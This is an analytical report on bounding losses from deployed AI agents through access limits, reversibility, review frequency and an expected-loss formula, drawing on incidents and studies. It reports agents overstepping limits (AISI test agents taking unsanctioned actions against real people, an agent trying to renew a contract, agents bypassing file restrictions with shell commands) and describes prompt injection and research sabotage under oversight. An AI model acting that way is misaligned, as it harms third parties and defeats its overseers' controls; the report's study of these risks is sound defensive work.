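Even a credential with sensible limits can permit actions that its owner never authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to pay for a renewal so that it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody gave the agent the job of doing.

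Companies can find such gaps only by examining what they have deployed. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard profile for each AI agent in a bank. If the bank's policy makes an agent read-only but its credential also allows writing, the simplest version of the profile records the conflict, and a more demanding version tests what the agent can actually do. They add that as its tools, model and credentials change, a deployment can exceed its limits without anyone deciding that it should. When many agents come from one shared platform, an overly broad credential template gives all of them the same excess access.

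### 122 runs with live internet access

An agent can also put a connection to a use for which nobody intended it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published AISI's *Incident Report* on a cybersecurity exercise it had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs for its own model, Claude Mythos 5:

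| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and they did not break out of their test environment. AISI did not anticipate that they would use this access to act on real people. It says it has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

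All seven models had internet access, but five did nothing out of bounds. Access therefore made such actions possible, but how often they occurred depended on the model. The exact rates (21% of runs for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol) deserve less weight because most of the 19 out-of-bounds actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules.

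The exercise had no comparison group of agents with restricted internet access, limited for instance to a few approved download sites. The counts therefore can't show how many of the actions a restriction would have prevented, or how much worse the agents would have done at the exercise. AISI decided not to wait for that evidence and now requires a justification for granting internet access, which was previously standard in such tests.

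### Harmless alone, dangerous together

Adding up a deployment's permissions one by one can also give the wrong answer. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out

Language models follow instructions in the material they read and can't reliably identify their source, so an attacker can email an agent that manages someone's inbox and ask it to forward private messages. This attack is called prompt injection, a term Willison coined.

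The theft fails if the agent lacks private data, untrusted content or an outward channel. Without private data there is nothing to steal, and without untrusted content the attacker has no way to give the agent instructions. Without an outward channel, the agent may follow the attacker's instructions but cannot send the data out. Outward channels are hard to eliminate, however, because loading a web page or an image sends a request to someone else's server, and the request can carry data. A link that the agent shows its user can also carry data out if the user clicks on it.

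Willison's main worry is that people assemble the combination without noticing. An agent may get one tool for reading email, another for searching company files and a third for opening web pages, each from a different supplier and each acceptable by itself. When researchers find this kind of vulnerability in a single product, the supplier can usually fix it, but no supplier is responsible for a combination that the user has put together. Users can check for the combination by noting which of the three properties each tool has and whether the tools together cover all three. With 20 tools, this avoids having to check 1,140 possible sets of three.

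Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule, with somewhat wider categories. An agent should have no more than two of the following within one session: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

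| Agent | What it has | How its designers restrict the third property |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | untrustworthy inputs, private data | a person confirms every booking and payment |
| Web research assistant | untrustworthy inputs, external communication | its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | sensitive systems, ability to change them | it reads only material from trusted authors |

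The rule is meant to address prompt injection, and Meta warns that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The storage system would satisfy the rule because it reads only the company's own records and so has only two of the three properties, but it could still delete the accounts archive. AISI's agents may also have satisfied it, since they worked on a simulated network and AISI mentions no private data, but the people they targeted were outside the test. Meta also concedes that human supervision, the fallback, can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

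Permissions can also combine across agents. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it. No agent could do all of this alone, so auditing each one separately would not reveal that the chain can move money.

### Twelve classes of action

Hsu and colleagues, whose lead author used to head the American agency that supervises national banks, sort what an agent can do in a financial firm into twelve classes:

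| Class | Example | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read or retrieve | search case files | not applicable |
| 2. Analyse or compute | run a simulation | not applicable |
| 3. Draft for a person | write a memo | fully |
| 4. Recommend or route | escalate a case | fully |
| 5. Write internally | add a case note | yes |
| 6. Submit or commit internally | merge code | partly |
| 7. Communicate externally | notify a customer | with difficulty |
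| 8. Transact within bounds | block a card | partly |
| 9. Move funds | release a wire transfer | no |
| 10. File with a regulator | report suspicious activity | no, and it has legal effect |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | alter permissions | no, and it amplifies other risks |
| 12. Delegate | create further agents | it amplifies other risks |

The classes are ordered by both reversibility and consequences, so blocking a card comes after notifying a customer even though a block is easier to undo. The last two classes correspond to the power to expand. Most of what the first four cover would not count as actions as this report uses the term.

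For each agent, the bank lists the classes the agent may use and those it may not. The bank can then check both lists against its existing permission systems and the agent's recorded tool calls.

Considering only the actions available, Hsu and colleagues use this scale to rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Most autonomy ladders would rank the agent as riskier because nobody supervises it, while a person approves everything the assistant does. But the agent can't move any money, whereas a single careless click on the assistant's draft completes an irreversible payment. Given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught, the approval step offers little protection.

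Safin and Balta similarly argue for an "autonomous monitor", a read-only agent that works almost without supervision. They consider it viable even under strict regulation because it can't alter any official record. However, their example scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, which requires some write access. Very few useful agents are fully read-only, because they have to put their results somewhere.

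### A read-only agent with medical records

Suppose a hospital gives an agent read access to the records of 200,000 patients to find those who have missed a follow-up appointment. The agent runs without supervision and can't change any records. At a bank, an assistant drafts wire transfers of up to $50,000, and a clerk approves each one with a click.

If the hospital's agent can only show its list to staff who are entitled to see the records, the ranking by Hsu and colleagues seems right. The list may be wrong, but the agent can't complete anything comparable to a $50,000 payment by itself.

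Suppose the hospital also lets the agent read referral letters from outside and look up drug names on the web. The agent still has no write access, but it now has all three of Willison's ingredients. A malicious letter could make it send out patients' records in its web requests. The bank may recover its $50,000, but the hospital cannot take back a diagnosis that a stranger has read. OpenAI points out that "disclosure cannot always be undone", even though reading changes nothing in the system that holds the data.

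OpenAI considers an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply. The approval controls what goes out by email, but the agent has still read the cases and could leak them by another permitted path. Data can also leave an organization without an attacker. If an outside company runs a hospital's model, the hospital may be sending that company every record the agent retrieves.

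Hsu and colleagues allow for part of this. Their profile records the sensitivity of an agent's data separately, and they say sensitivity can materially raise the risk of a read-only deployment. They leave data theft through security flaws out of scope. Their comparison is therefore sound for actions alone, but a hospital could not rely on it, because "read-only" describes only what the agent can do to the records. The hospital also needs to know where the agent can send what it has read.

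### Does narrow access make agents useless?

An agent with very little access can't do much. Safin and Balta accept that constraints that are too tight leave negligible practical benefit. Meta says its internal coding agent needs some access to live systems to solve meaningful problems.

The objection is weak for the storage job. The system has to delete volumes from a list of 12,000, so limiting its credential to those volumes wouldn't make it less useful to the company. Least privilege removes only the access a job doesn't need, but that is hard to determine for open-ended work. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need to fix an unfamiliar bug, so whoever sets it up will grant either too little access, leaving the agent stuck, or far more than necessary.

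OpenAI recommends granting access in pieces as the work proceeds. Each task gets a token that records who requested the task and why. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action, and sensitive steps require a new grant. This way, an agent could use fifty systems over a month without holding credentials for more than two at once.

Short-lived credentials limit losses from theft better than losses from the system's own mistakes. Suppose the storage system receives a new credential every hour, each covering the next 360 volumes. Someone who steals one credential can delete at most 360 volumes. But the system's mistaken assumption about volumes that nobody has opened for 90 days affects every batch, and if a program issues the credentials automatically, the system will work through all 12,000. To limit that loss, somebody has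 to check each batch before the program issues the next credential.

A company can also let an agent prepare a change but not complete it. OpenAI describes a coding agent that can inspect a private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but can't merge its own work. If a file in the repository contains an instruction to disable a security test, the agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but the change does not reach the live product. This preserves most of the agent's usefulness, but each finished piece of work needs a review.

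An agent's usefulness also affects safety, because people remove limits that get in their way. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. If people switch off a strict limit because it interrupts the agent dozens of times a day, the agent can end up with more access than a looser limit would have given it. The strictest limits belong on things that the work almost never requires, such as backups and permission settings.

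## How the four variables combine into expected loss

The storage company can restrict a credential or shorten a review interval. These changes have no common unit, but both affect how much money the company can expect to lose. A simple formula estimates this expected loss when errors are independent, meaning that one wrong action does not make the next more likely to be wrong.

### A formula for independent errors

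The formula needs seven quantities:

- *r*: actions per hour
- *p*: the chance that an action is harmful
- *i*: the share of harmful actions that nobody can undo
- *H*: the loss from each of those
- *d*: what a reversible error costs for every hour that it stays uncorrected
- *T*: hours between reviews
- *c*: the catch rate of each review

Multiplying r by T gives the number of steps between reviews, and i describes reversibility. Breadth of access has no separate symbol because H and d already depend on what each action can affect.

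An irreversible error costs H no matter when somebody notices it. The cost of a reversible error depends on how long it goes undetected:

1. An error can occur at any moment between two reviews, so the next review comes T/2 hours later on average.
2. Each review catches the error with probability c, so it takes 1/c reviews on average. After the first, that makes 1/c − 1 further reviews, each adding T hours.
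3. The mean undetected time is therefore T/2 + T(1/c − 1), or T(1/c − 1/2).

The system takes r·p harmful actions an hour, which gives:

loss per hour = r·p·[i·H + (1 − i)·d·T(1/c − 1/2)]

Approval before action multiplies the whole loss by (1 − b), where b is the share of harmful actions the approver refuses. Review after action reduces only the second term in the brackets.

Suppose a system takes 100 actions an hour, of which one in a thousand is harmful. Of the harmful actions, 0.8% are irreversible and cost $100,000 each. A reversible error costs $50 an hour. Somebody reviews the work every eight hours and catches half of the errors. These numbers are invented except for the 0.8%, which is Anthropic's estimate for tool calls in general. The share among harmful actions could be quite different.

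Reversible errors then go undetected for 12 hours on average and cost $600 each. The average harmful action costs about $1,395, of which $800 comes from irreversible errors and $595 from reversible ones. With one harmful action every ten hours, the company loses about $140 an hour. An approver who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would lower the loss to $121 an hour.

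### Halving each variable

| What the company halves | Loss per hour | Change per hour | Change per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | – | – |
| Action rate | $70 | −50% | none |
| Access (H and d) | $70 | −50% | −50% |
| Irreversible share | $100 | −28% | −28% |
| Review interval | $110 | −21% | −21% |

Action rate ties for first place only if the company counts its losses by the hour. Dividing the formula by r gives the loss per action, about $1.40, and r no longer appears in it. A job of 12,000 actions therefore has an expected loss of about $16,700 whether it takes twelve hours or five days, as long as T and c stay the same.

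A faster system gives its reviewers more to read, so they may catch a smaller share of its errors. If the rate rises from 100 to 1,000 actions an hour, a person who reviews the log every eight hours has to check 8,000 actions instead of 800. If this lowers the catch rate from 50% to 5%, the loss per action rises about sixfold, to $8.54. For a job of fixed size, speed raises the loss from independent errors only by overloading the reviewer.

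If the reviewer instead checks after every 800 actions, as before, the reviews are 48 minutes apart and the loss per action falls to $0.86. The faster system is then safer, because each error has less time to do damage. It needs no more reviewing per action, but a reviewer has to be available ten times as often.

The order of the last two rows depends on the values used. When reviews are more than about eleven hours apart, halving the interval between them reduces expected loss more than halving the irreversible share does. For a system with only a nightly report, halving the interval reduces expected loss by 35%, and halving the irreversible share reduces it by 15%.

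### Two ways the average misleads

The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of obvious errors and 5% of subtle ones, and half of all errors are subtle. A new error still has a 50% chance of being caught at its first review, but subtle errors usually go undetected through many reviews. The mean undetected time rises from 12 hours to about 80, and the company loses about $480 an hour instead of $140. Using a single catch rate measured on a mixture of errors can therefore greatly underestimate the loss.

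The formula also treats a reversible error as reversible forever. If the recovery window is 48 hours, long enough for six reviews, the chance that all six miss an error is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. That is twice the share of harmful actions that were irreversible from the start. If each error missed this way costs $100,000, as an irreversible one does, the hourly loss rises to about $290.

In that case, halving the review interval cuts the loss by 62%, because twelve reviews would fit into the recovery window and hardly any error would go undetected through all of them. Extending the window to thirty days would reduce the loss nearly as much without any additional reviews. Reviews and recovery windows reduce the loss far more together than either does alone, and a company that chooses them separately is likely to overlook this combined effect.

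### One fault, 800 wrong actions

A systematic fault, such as the storage system's 90-day assumption or Knight Capital's leftover code, makes a long run of actions wrong in the same way. Once such a fault is active, p hardly matters. What matters is how many actions the system takes before somebody looks:

loss before the first review = r·T × loss per wrong action, up to the limit of what the system can reach

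With the same numbers as before, the system takes 800 wrong actions in eight hours. Irreversible actions add an average of $800 per wrong action, and reversible ones add $198 because they go uncorrected for four hours on average before the review, for a total loss of about $800,000. Independent errors would take eight months to cause the same loss, so a systematic fault that appeared once every eight months would double the company's losses.

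That total assumes the first review finds the fault. If each review has a 50% chance of finding it, the expected loss rises to about $2.2 million. A reviewer who sees 800 examples of the same mistake should have a better chance than that, unless they share the assumption that caused it or check the wrong thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could have exposed the faults.

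Halving each variable now has a different effect, which also depends on whether the system runs out of items to damage. In the right-hand column, the credential covers only 300 items, which the system finishes in three hours, and the loss is about $337,000.

| What the company halves | Ample access | Only 300 items within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Review interval | −55% | −18% |
| Action rate | −50% | −7% |
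| Irreversible share | −40% | −36% |
| Value of each item within reach | −50% | −50% |
| Number of items within reach | none | −48% |

With ample access, the review interval goes from the least important variable to the most important. Halving it halves both the number of wrong actions and the time each stands uncorrected. Halving the action rate now saves money even on a job of fixed size, because fewer actions happen before the review. With a tight credential, both variables matter much less, because the system has done all the damage its access allows long before the review.

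Limiting the size of each action doesn't cap the total loss. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page includes an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Each order stays within the limit, but together they could waste about 333,000 rupees. A weekly review would have stopped the agent after about ten orders, and a monthly budget would have capped the total even if nobody had noticed the problem.

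Many companies keep r·T small for now. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In the example, ten wrong actions would cost about $8,000, a hundredth of the loss from 800 wrong actions.

The company can get much of this benefit by holding its first review earlier. A person who checks after 15 minutes sees 25 actions, and a fault they recognise then has cost about $20,000. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach similar advice through different reasoning. They model how to space a fixed number of reviews over a long piece of work, such as a literature review or a website. In their model, the agent drifts further from what its user wants the longer it works alone, and each later review takes more effort because there is more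 to read. The gaps between reviews in the best schedule therefore stay the same or grow.

The result assumes that the drift after each review follows the same pattern throughout the job. This assumption fails for a storage system that reaches the accounts department's volumes only on the second day, because the system would pass an early review and go wrong afterwards. If errors are independent and every review costs the same, reviews should be evenly spaced. Early reviews mainly protect against faults present from the start.

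### Errors that lead to more errors

Real agents probably fall somewhere between the two cases. An agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output then makes its next diagnosis worse. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in two sets of records. The first covered 78 test sessions with coding agents, which contained 52 incidents. The second covered 9,017 decisions by agents on multi-step tasks, 270 of which were failures.

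One method predicted the next incident in each set using only the context, such as the model and the task. A second method added a *Hawkes process*, in which every incident raises the rate of further incidents by an amount that fades over time. Including the incident history improved the predictions on both sets.

This is evidence against strict independence, but it doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Some tasks may be harder than the recorded context shows, which would also make errors cluster. Yan and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and their labels for the coding incidents are provisional. They also cite a more direct experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who inserted mistakes into a model's earlier steps and found that its accuracy on later steps fell. The effect did not appear in the tested versions that reason at length before answering.

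The loss formula can account for errors that trigger a modest number of further errors. If each error triggers n more on average, and these trigger others in turn, one original error grows into 1/(1 − n) errors. With n = 0.5, the company loses $280 an hour instead of $140. With n = 0.9, it loses $1,400. As n approaches 1, the errors no longer die out by themselves and the situation resembles a systematic fault, where the damage ends only through a review or when the system reaches the limit of its access.

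A fixed review interval also makes less sense if errors cluster, because the best time to check a system is then soon after a mistake. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, a supervisor who handed control back and forth according to recent incidents did better than one who always kept control or always gave it up. But the simulated supervisor learned of every incident immediately, and few real supervisors do.

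### A single ruinous action

Some actions could end the company. Suppose one action in a hundred million does so by causing $50 million of irreversible damage. At 100 actions an hour around the clock, the system takes 876,000 actions a year, so the chance of ruin is just under 1% a year.

This adds $50 an hour to the expected loss, compared with $140 from ordinary errors. But expected loss is an average over many hours, and a company that goes bankrupt doesn't operate long enough for its losses to average out. A company that would not accept a 1% annual chance of ruin should treat such actions separately instead of adding their expected loss to the total.

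More frequent reviews after the fact don't help, because there are no further ruinous actions to prevent after the first. Running at half speed halves the chance of ruin per year but not per job. An approver who would refuse half of such actions halves the risk. A backup that the system cannot reach may reduce ruin to an expensive but recoverable loss. A credential that doesn't permit the action removes the risk, provided that the access controls work.

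### How many actions should a person review?

Reviewing costs money too. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a formula for the best share of actions to leave unreviewed. Let u be that share, v the cost of one review and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action. A further number, β, describes how much worse the harm gets when other actions also go unreviewed and errors spread through them:

cost per action = v(1 − u) + h·u(1 + β·u)

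The cost is lowest at u = (v − h)/(2βh), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If the expected harm from an average action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, a person should review every action. Otherwise, some actions should go unreviewed.

The book's example sets β at 1.5 and gives 0.78 as the best unreviewed share for an agent whose expected harm is "a third of review cost". The formula gives 0.67 for that ratio, and 0.78 for a ratio of 0.3. The book also states that full autonomy is not worthwhile when errors spread, but with β = 1.5 the formula gives a best unreviewed share of 1 once expected harm falls below a quarter of review cost. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the parameters, so these mistakes affect the illustration more than the idea.

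The more serious weakness is that the model treats every reviewed action as harmless. In the earlier example, an action causes $1.40 of expected loss. If a review takes one minute at a wage of $30 an hour, it costs 50 cents, so by the formula every action should be reviewed. But a reviewer who stops 13.6% of harmful actions prevents only 19 cents of expected loss per review. Reviewing all 100 actions each hour would cost $50 and save $19. Reviewing every action pays for itself only if the reviewer stops at least 36% of harmful actions.

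Turan also found that the best share of actions to review depends on the reviewer. When a missed catastrophe counted fifty times as much as a false alarm and the simulated reviewer caught everything, sending almost every action for review gave the lowest expected loss. Turan's recommendations to review a smaller share hold only when the simulation includes reviewer fatigue.

Reviewing the same share of every kind of action is also a poor target, because some actions put much more at risk than others. Suppose that irreversible actions make up the same share of all the system's actions as of its harmful ones. Then the system takes fewer than one irreversible action an hour, and each carries an expected loss of $100. Reviewing only these costs 40 cents an hour and, even at a 13.6% catch rate, saves about $11. That is more than half the benefit of reviewing everything, for less than a hundredth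 of the cost, and a reviewer who sees only one request an hour should catch considerably more than 13.6%. This approach requires labels that correctly identify irreversible actions, and such labels are often wrong.

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) comes closer to this approach. Its cost formula includes a gate that determines whether the agent proceeds or a person takes the decision in each state of a business process. The total cost then depends on how often the process reaches each state. Even a good estimate of the agent's overall accuracy would not be enough to set this gate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's for both to reach 76% reliability.

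### Multiplying and scoring

Some published models combine the variables more crudely. Darapaneni and colleagues express expected harm as the product of the chance of failure, the value exposed, the agent's authority, and the number of steps a failure spreads through before somebody catches it. They offer this formula as a conceptual aid, and it is useful for showing that a company can reduce harm by narrowing authority and adding checks, even if it can't make the model more accurate.

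If the factors are simply multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the harm. This is roughly right for a systematic fault with plenty to damage. It is wrong for the review interval when errors are independent, because noticing an irreversible loss sooner doesn't reduce it. The product also has no separate factor for reversibility.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, calculate a risk score for AI agents in banks:

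score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds 0.5 to 5 points, with the fewest for tools that only read internal data and the most for tools that make irreversible changes. The total for tools is capped at 20. The highest possible score is 38, and agents that score at least 28.5 are in the top risk tier.

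Suppose the storage system has an impact of 8 and one tool, which deletes volumes permanently:

| Deployment | Autonomy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before each deletion | 1 | 6.8 |
| Deletes, reports nightly | 3 | 16.4 |
| One copy, no review | 5 | 26 |
| Hundred copies, no review | 5 | 26 |

The score counts an agent's tools but not how often it uses them, so a hundred copies of the agent score the same as one. If the storage provider made deletions recoverable, the tool would add 2.5 points instead of 5, and the score would fall from 26 to 25. Under the loss formula, by contrast, making every action recoverable would remove more than half of the loss from independent errors. Adding an approval prompt lowers the score from 26 to 6.8, as though the approver caught nearly everything.

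The impact scale also overlaps with the autonomy scale. The top example on the impact scale is an agent that can write directly to a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so the lack of review counts towards both scores.

Narayanan and Nagaraj designed the score to sort a bank's agents into three tiers, and for that purpose it has an advantage over a simple sum. Because of the cap on tools, an agent with sixty read-only tools stays in the lowest tier, where it most likely belongs. But the score is not proportional to expected loss, so a company shouldn't use it to decide whether to spend money on backups or reviewers.

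### When no few decisions matter much

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the same quantities in *low stakes alignment* (2021) while trying to separate two problems in training an AI system: giving it a good objective, and making sure it never does something disastrous in an unfamiliar situation. He defined a setting in which the second problem disappears. A situation is *low-stakes* if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

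The formal version uses two numbers, ρ and k. The weight ρ is the most that any single decision can matter if the system behaves well afterwards. The latency k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can train it on the results of an earlier one. The most damage the system can do before retraining is then ρ·k, and the stakes are low if this is small compared with the total value at stake.

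The goal is for the system to fall short of a well-behaved one by at most a constant times ρ·k·√N over N decisions. Quadrupling the number of decisions doubles this bound, so the average shortfall allowed per decision shrinks as the system keeps learning.

Here, k resembles the number of steps between reviews, and reversibility and access largely determine ρ. ρ·k has the same form as the loss from a systematic fault, except that it uses the worst possible action instead of the average one. In the worked example, if any of the 800 actions could cost $100,000, ρ·k is $80 million, a hundred times the expected loss of $800,000. If the company removed every irreversible action, the worst error would cost $400 by the next review and ρ·k would be $320,000. A large company could then call the situation low-stakes, which it could hardly do at $80 million.

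Besides regular reviews, the condition requires somebody to recognise the bad decisions and change the system's behaviour, so k has to include the time this takes. A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it and has to rely on new instructions or narrower credentials. The system must also be unable to corrupt the retraining or take control of resources in the meantime. The mathematical guarantee holds for a class of simple learning problems that doesn't include neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but doesn't claim to have proved it.

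He points out that low stakes in this sense don't imply safety. Even if every big change had to be spread over thousands of days, things could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understood. In the loss formula, this corresponds to a catch rate c close to zero. As c approaches zero, the mean undetected time T(1/c − 1/2) grows without limit, however short the review interval T is.

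Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the condition to a specific deployment. An AI company lets a highly capable agent do research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The danger they examine most closely is that the agent sabotages the research. Their argument has three main steps:

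1. Training, which continues during the deployment, keeps the share of bad actions below some small limit.
2. Sabotage that escapes detection would take a certain number of bad actions, even if the agent chose each one as cleverly as possible.
3. At that error rate, the agent cannot take so many bad actions in one run.

The deployment limits every variable except the action rate. The agent has little access to the outside world, each run is short, and the reset undoes most of what the agent did inside the data centre. Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument fails where a few actions could cause a disaster, and that it probably won't cover the most dangerous systems. The argument also fails if the agent can spread its sabotage over several runs, either by interfering with the reset or by coordinating with copies of the same model without communicating.

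The third step also depends on how errors cluster. Suppose one action in a thousand is bad and a run contains a thousand actions. If the errors are independent, a typical run contains about one bad action, and a run with ten or more would occur about once in nine million. But the same average could also come from 999 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. Training that continues during a run might correct the agent before it took many bad actions. Without such correction, a low average error rate tells us very little about how bad the worst run could be.

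## Evidence and rival answers on which variable matters most

How the loss formula ranks the variables depends on the inputs, and most of the inputs so far were invented. The largest public set of real figures comes from Anthropic, which randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that other companies' systems made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026.

### Risk and autonomy in a million tool calls

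For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff couldn't read the customers' data. Claude read each call instead, together with the instructions and conversation around it, and scored it twice on a scale from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that an error would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it is working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. These are some of the clusters with the highest averages:

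| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary-looking features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Stealing credentials in security tests | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
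| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few clusters combine high risk with high autonomy, and Anthropic believes that many of the apparent thefts are evaluations. The score for medical records shows that a call can be risky without changing anything.

Claude estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% were irreversible. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible call.

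### What the averages hide

A share of 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls. If an irreversible call causes, on average, a hundred times the loss of any other call, these calls account for 45% of the total loss. At a thousand times, they account for 89%. The headline figures also don't show how the groups overlap. A person may have approved nearly all of the 8,000 calls or hardly any, and the expected loss is very different in the two cases.

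Averaging within clusters hides rare actions in the same way. The cryptocurrency cluster would have a mean risk of 2.2 if every trade were fairly harmless, or if 13% of the trades scored 10 and the rest scored 1.

Because Anthropic sampled calls and not deployments, agents that make many calls carry more weight in its figures. Suppose one coding agent makes 9,900 reversible edits while a hundred payment agents each make a single irreversible transfer. Then 1% of the calls are irreversible, even though 99% of the deployments take an irreversible action. Software engineering made up nearly half of the real sample. The sample also includes calls that only look something up, which don't count as actions. If half of the calls were lookups, the irreversible share of actions would be about twice the irreversible share of calls.

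Anthropic acknowledges the other weaknesses. Claude assigned the scores, which are better for comparing calls than for judging any one of them. Examining calls one at a time can't reveal harm that builds up over a sequence. The 73% figure for human involvement, like Anthropic's others, is probably too high, although customers may also review work in ways that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic couldn't distinguish real use from testing or tell whether the trades went through. It also dropped clusters with too few calls or customers, which would exclude a dangerous use that only one company has.

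The sample does show that most calls are mundane, but it contains no losses, so it can't show which variable causes them.

### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub issues, where users report faults in software, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The paper excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of these reports, 158 described harm that had occurred, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect.

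The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and they reviewed its output. They assigned causes to the model, to the user's review and to the "harness", the program that carries out the model's tool calls and enforces limits on them. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Model** | **168** |
| It took a wrong action | 130 |
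| It did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| It followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| **Harness** | **218** |
| Its guardrails failed | 147 |
| Its rules were too rigid for the task | 130 |
| **User review** | **105** |
| The user had switched approvals off | 80 |
| The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 |

Harness failures are largely failures to limit access. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools, but the agent could get around the restriction with a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). For example, it could use a command to print the contents of a file that the reading tool was not allowed to open. In 52 reports, a filter checked the wording of commands and failed to detect what they would do.

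The review figures suggest that most of these users had turned the prompts off rather than overlooked a dangerous request. The researchers blame the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session. At least 74 of the 105 reports involve no uninformative prompt, so better wording alone wouldn't have helped those users.

In 42% of the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. Users noticed at once in 83% of cases where this was known, but the agent usually carried on as if nothing had happened.

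Access appears in more reports than human review does, and irreversibility appears in a large minority of them. Action rate is missing because the researchers didn't record it.

### Changing one variable in seven incidents

Individual incidents allow a more direct test, because it is possible to change one variable on paper and work out what would probably have happened. The table does this for seven cases from earlier sections, with the same four changes in each:

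- The system acts at a tenth of its actual rate.
- A person approves risky actions in advance or, if there are too many, checks the work ten times as often.
- The people affected can restore anything the system changes for thirty days.
- The system has only the access its task requires, with a limit on any money it can commit.

| Incident | Lower rate | Closer review | Thirty-day undo | Narrower access |
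|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | shrinks the loss | little effect | not available | prevents nearly all of it |
| AI Village's invented contact list, 2025 | little effect | little effect | little effect | little effect |
| Replit's deleted database, 2025 | little effect | might prevent it | largely in place | prevents it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | little effect | might prevent it | shrinks it | prevents it |
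| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | shrinks it | shrinks it | shrinks it | prevents it if the limits hold |
| AISI's cybersecurity exercise, 2026 | little effect | might prevent some actions | little effect | probably prevents most actions |
| 48,218 deleted files, September 2026 | little effect | unlikely to prevent it | shrinks it | prevents it |

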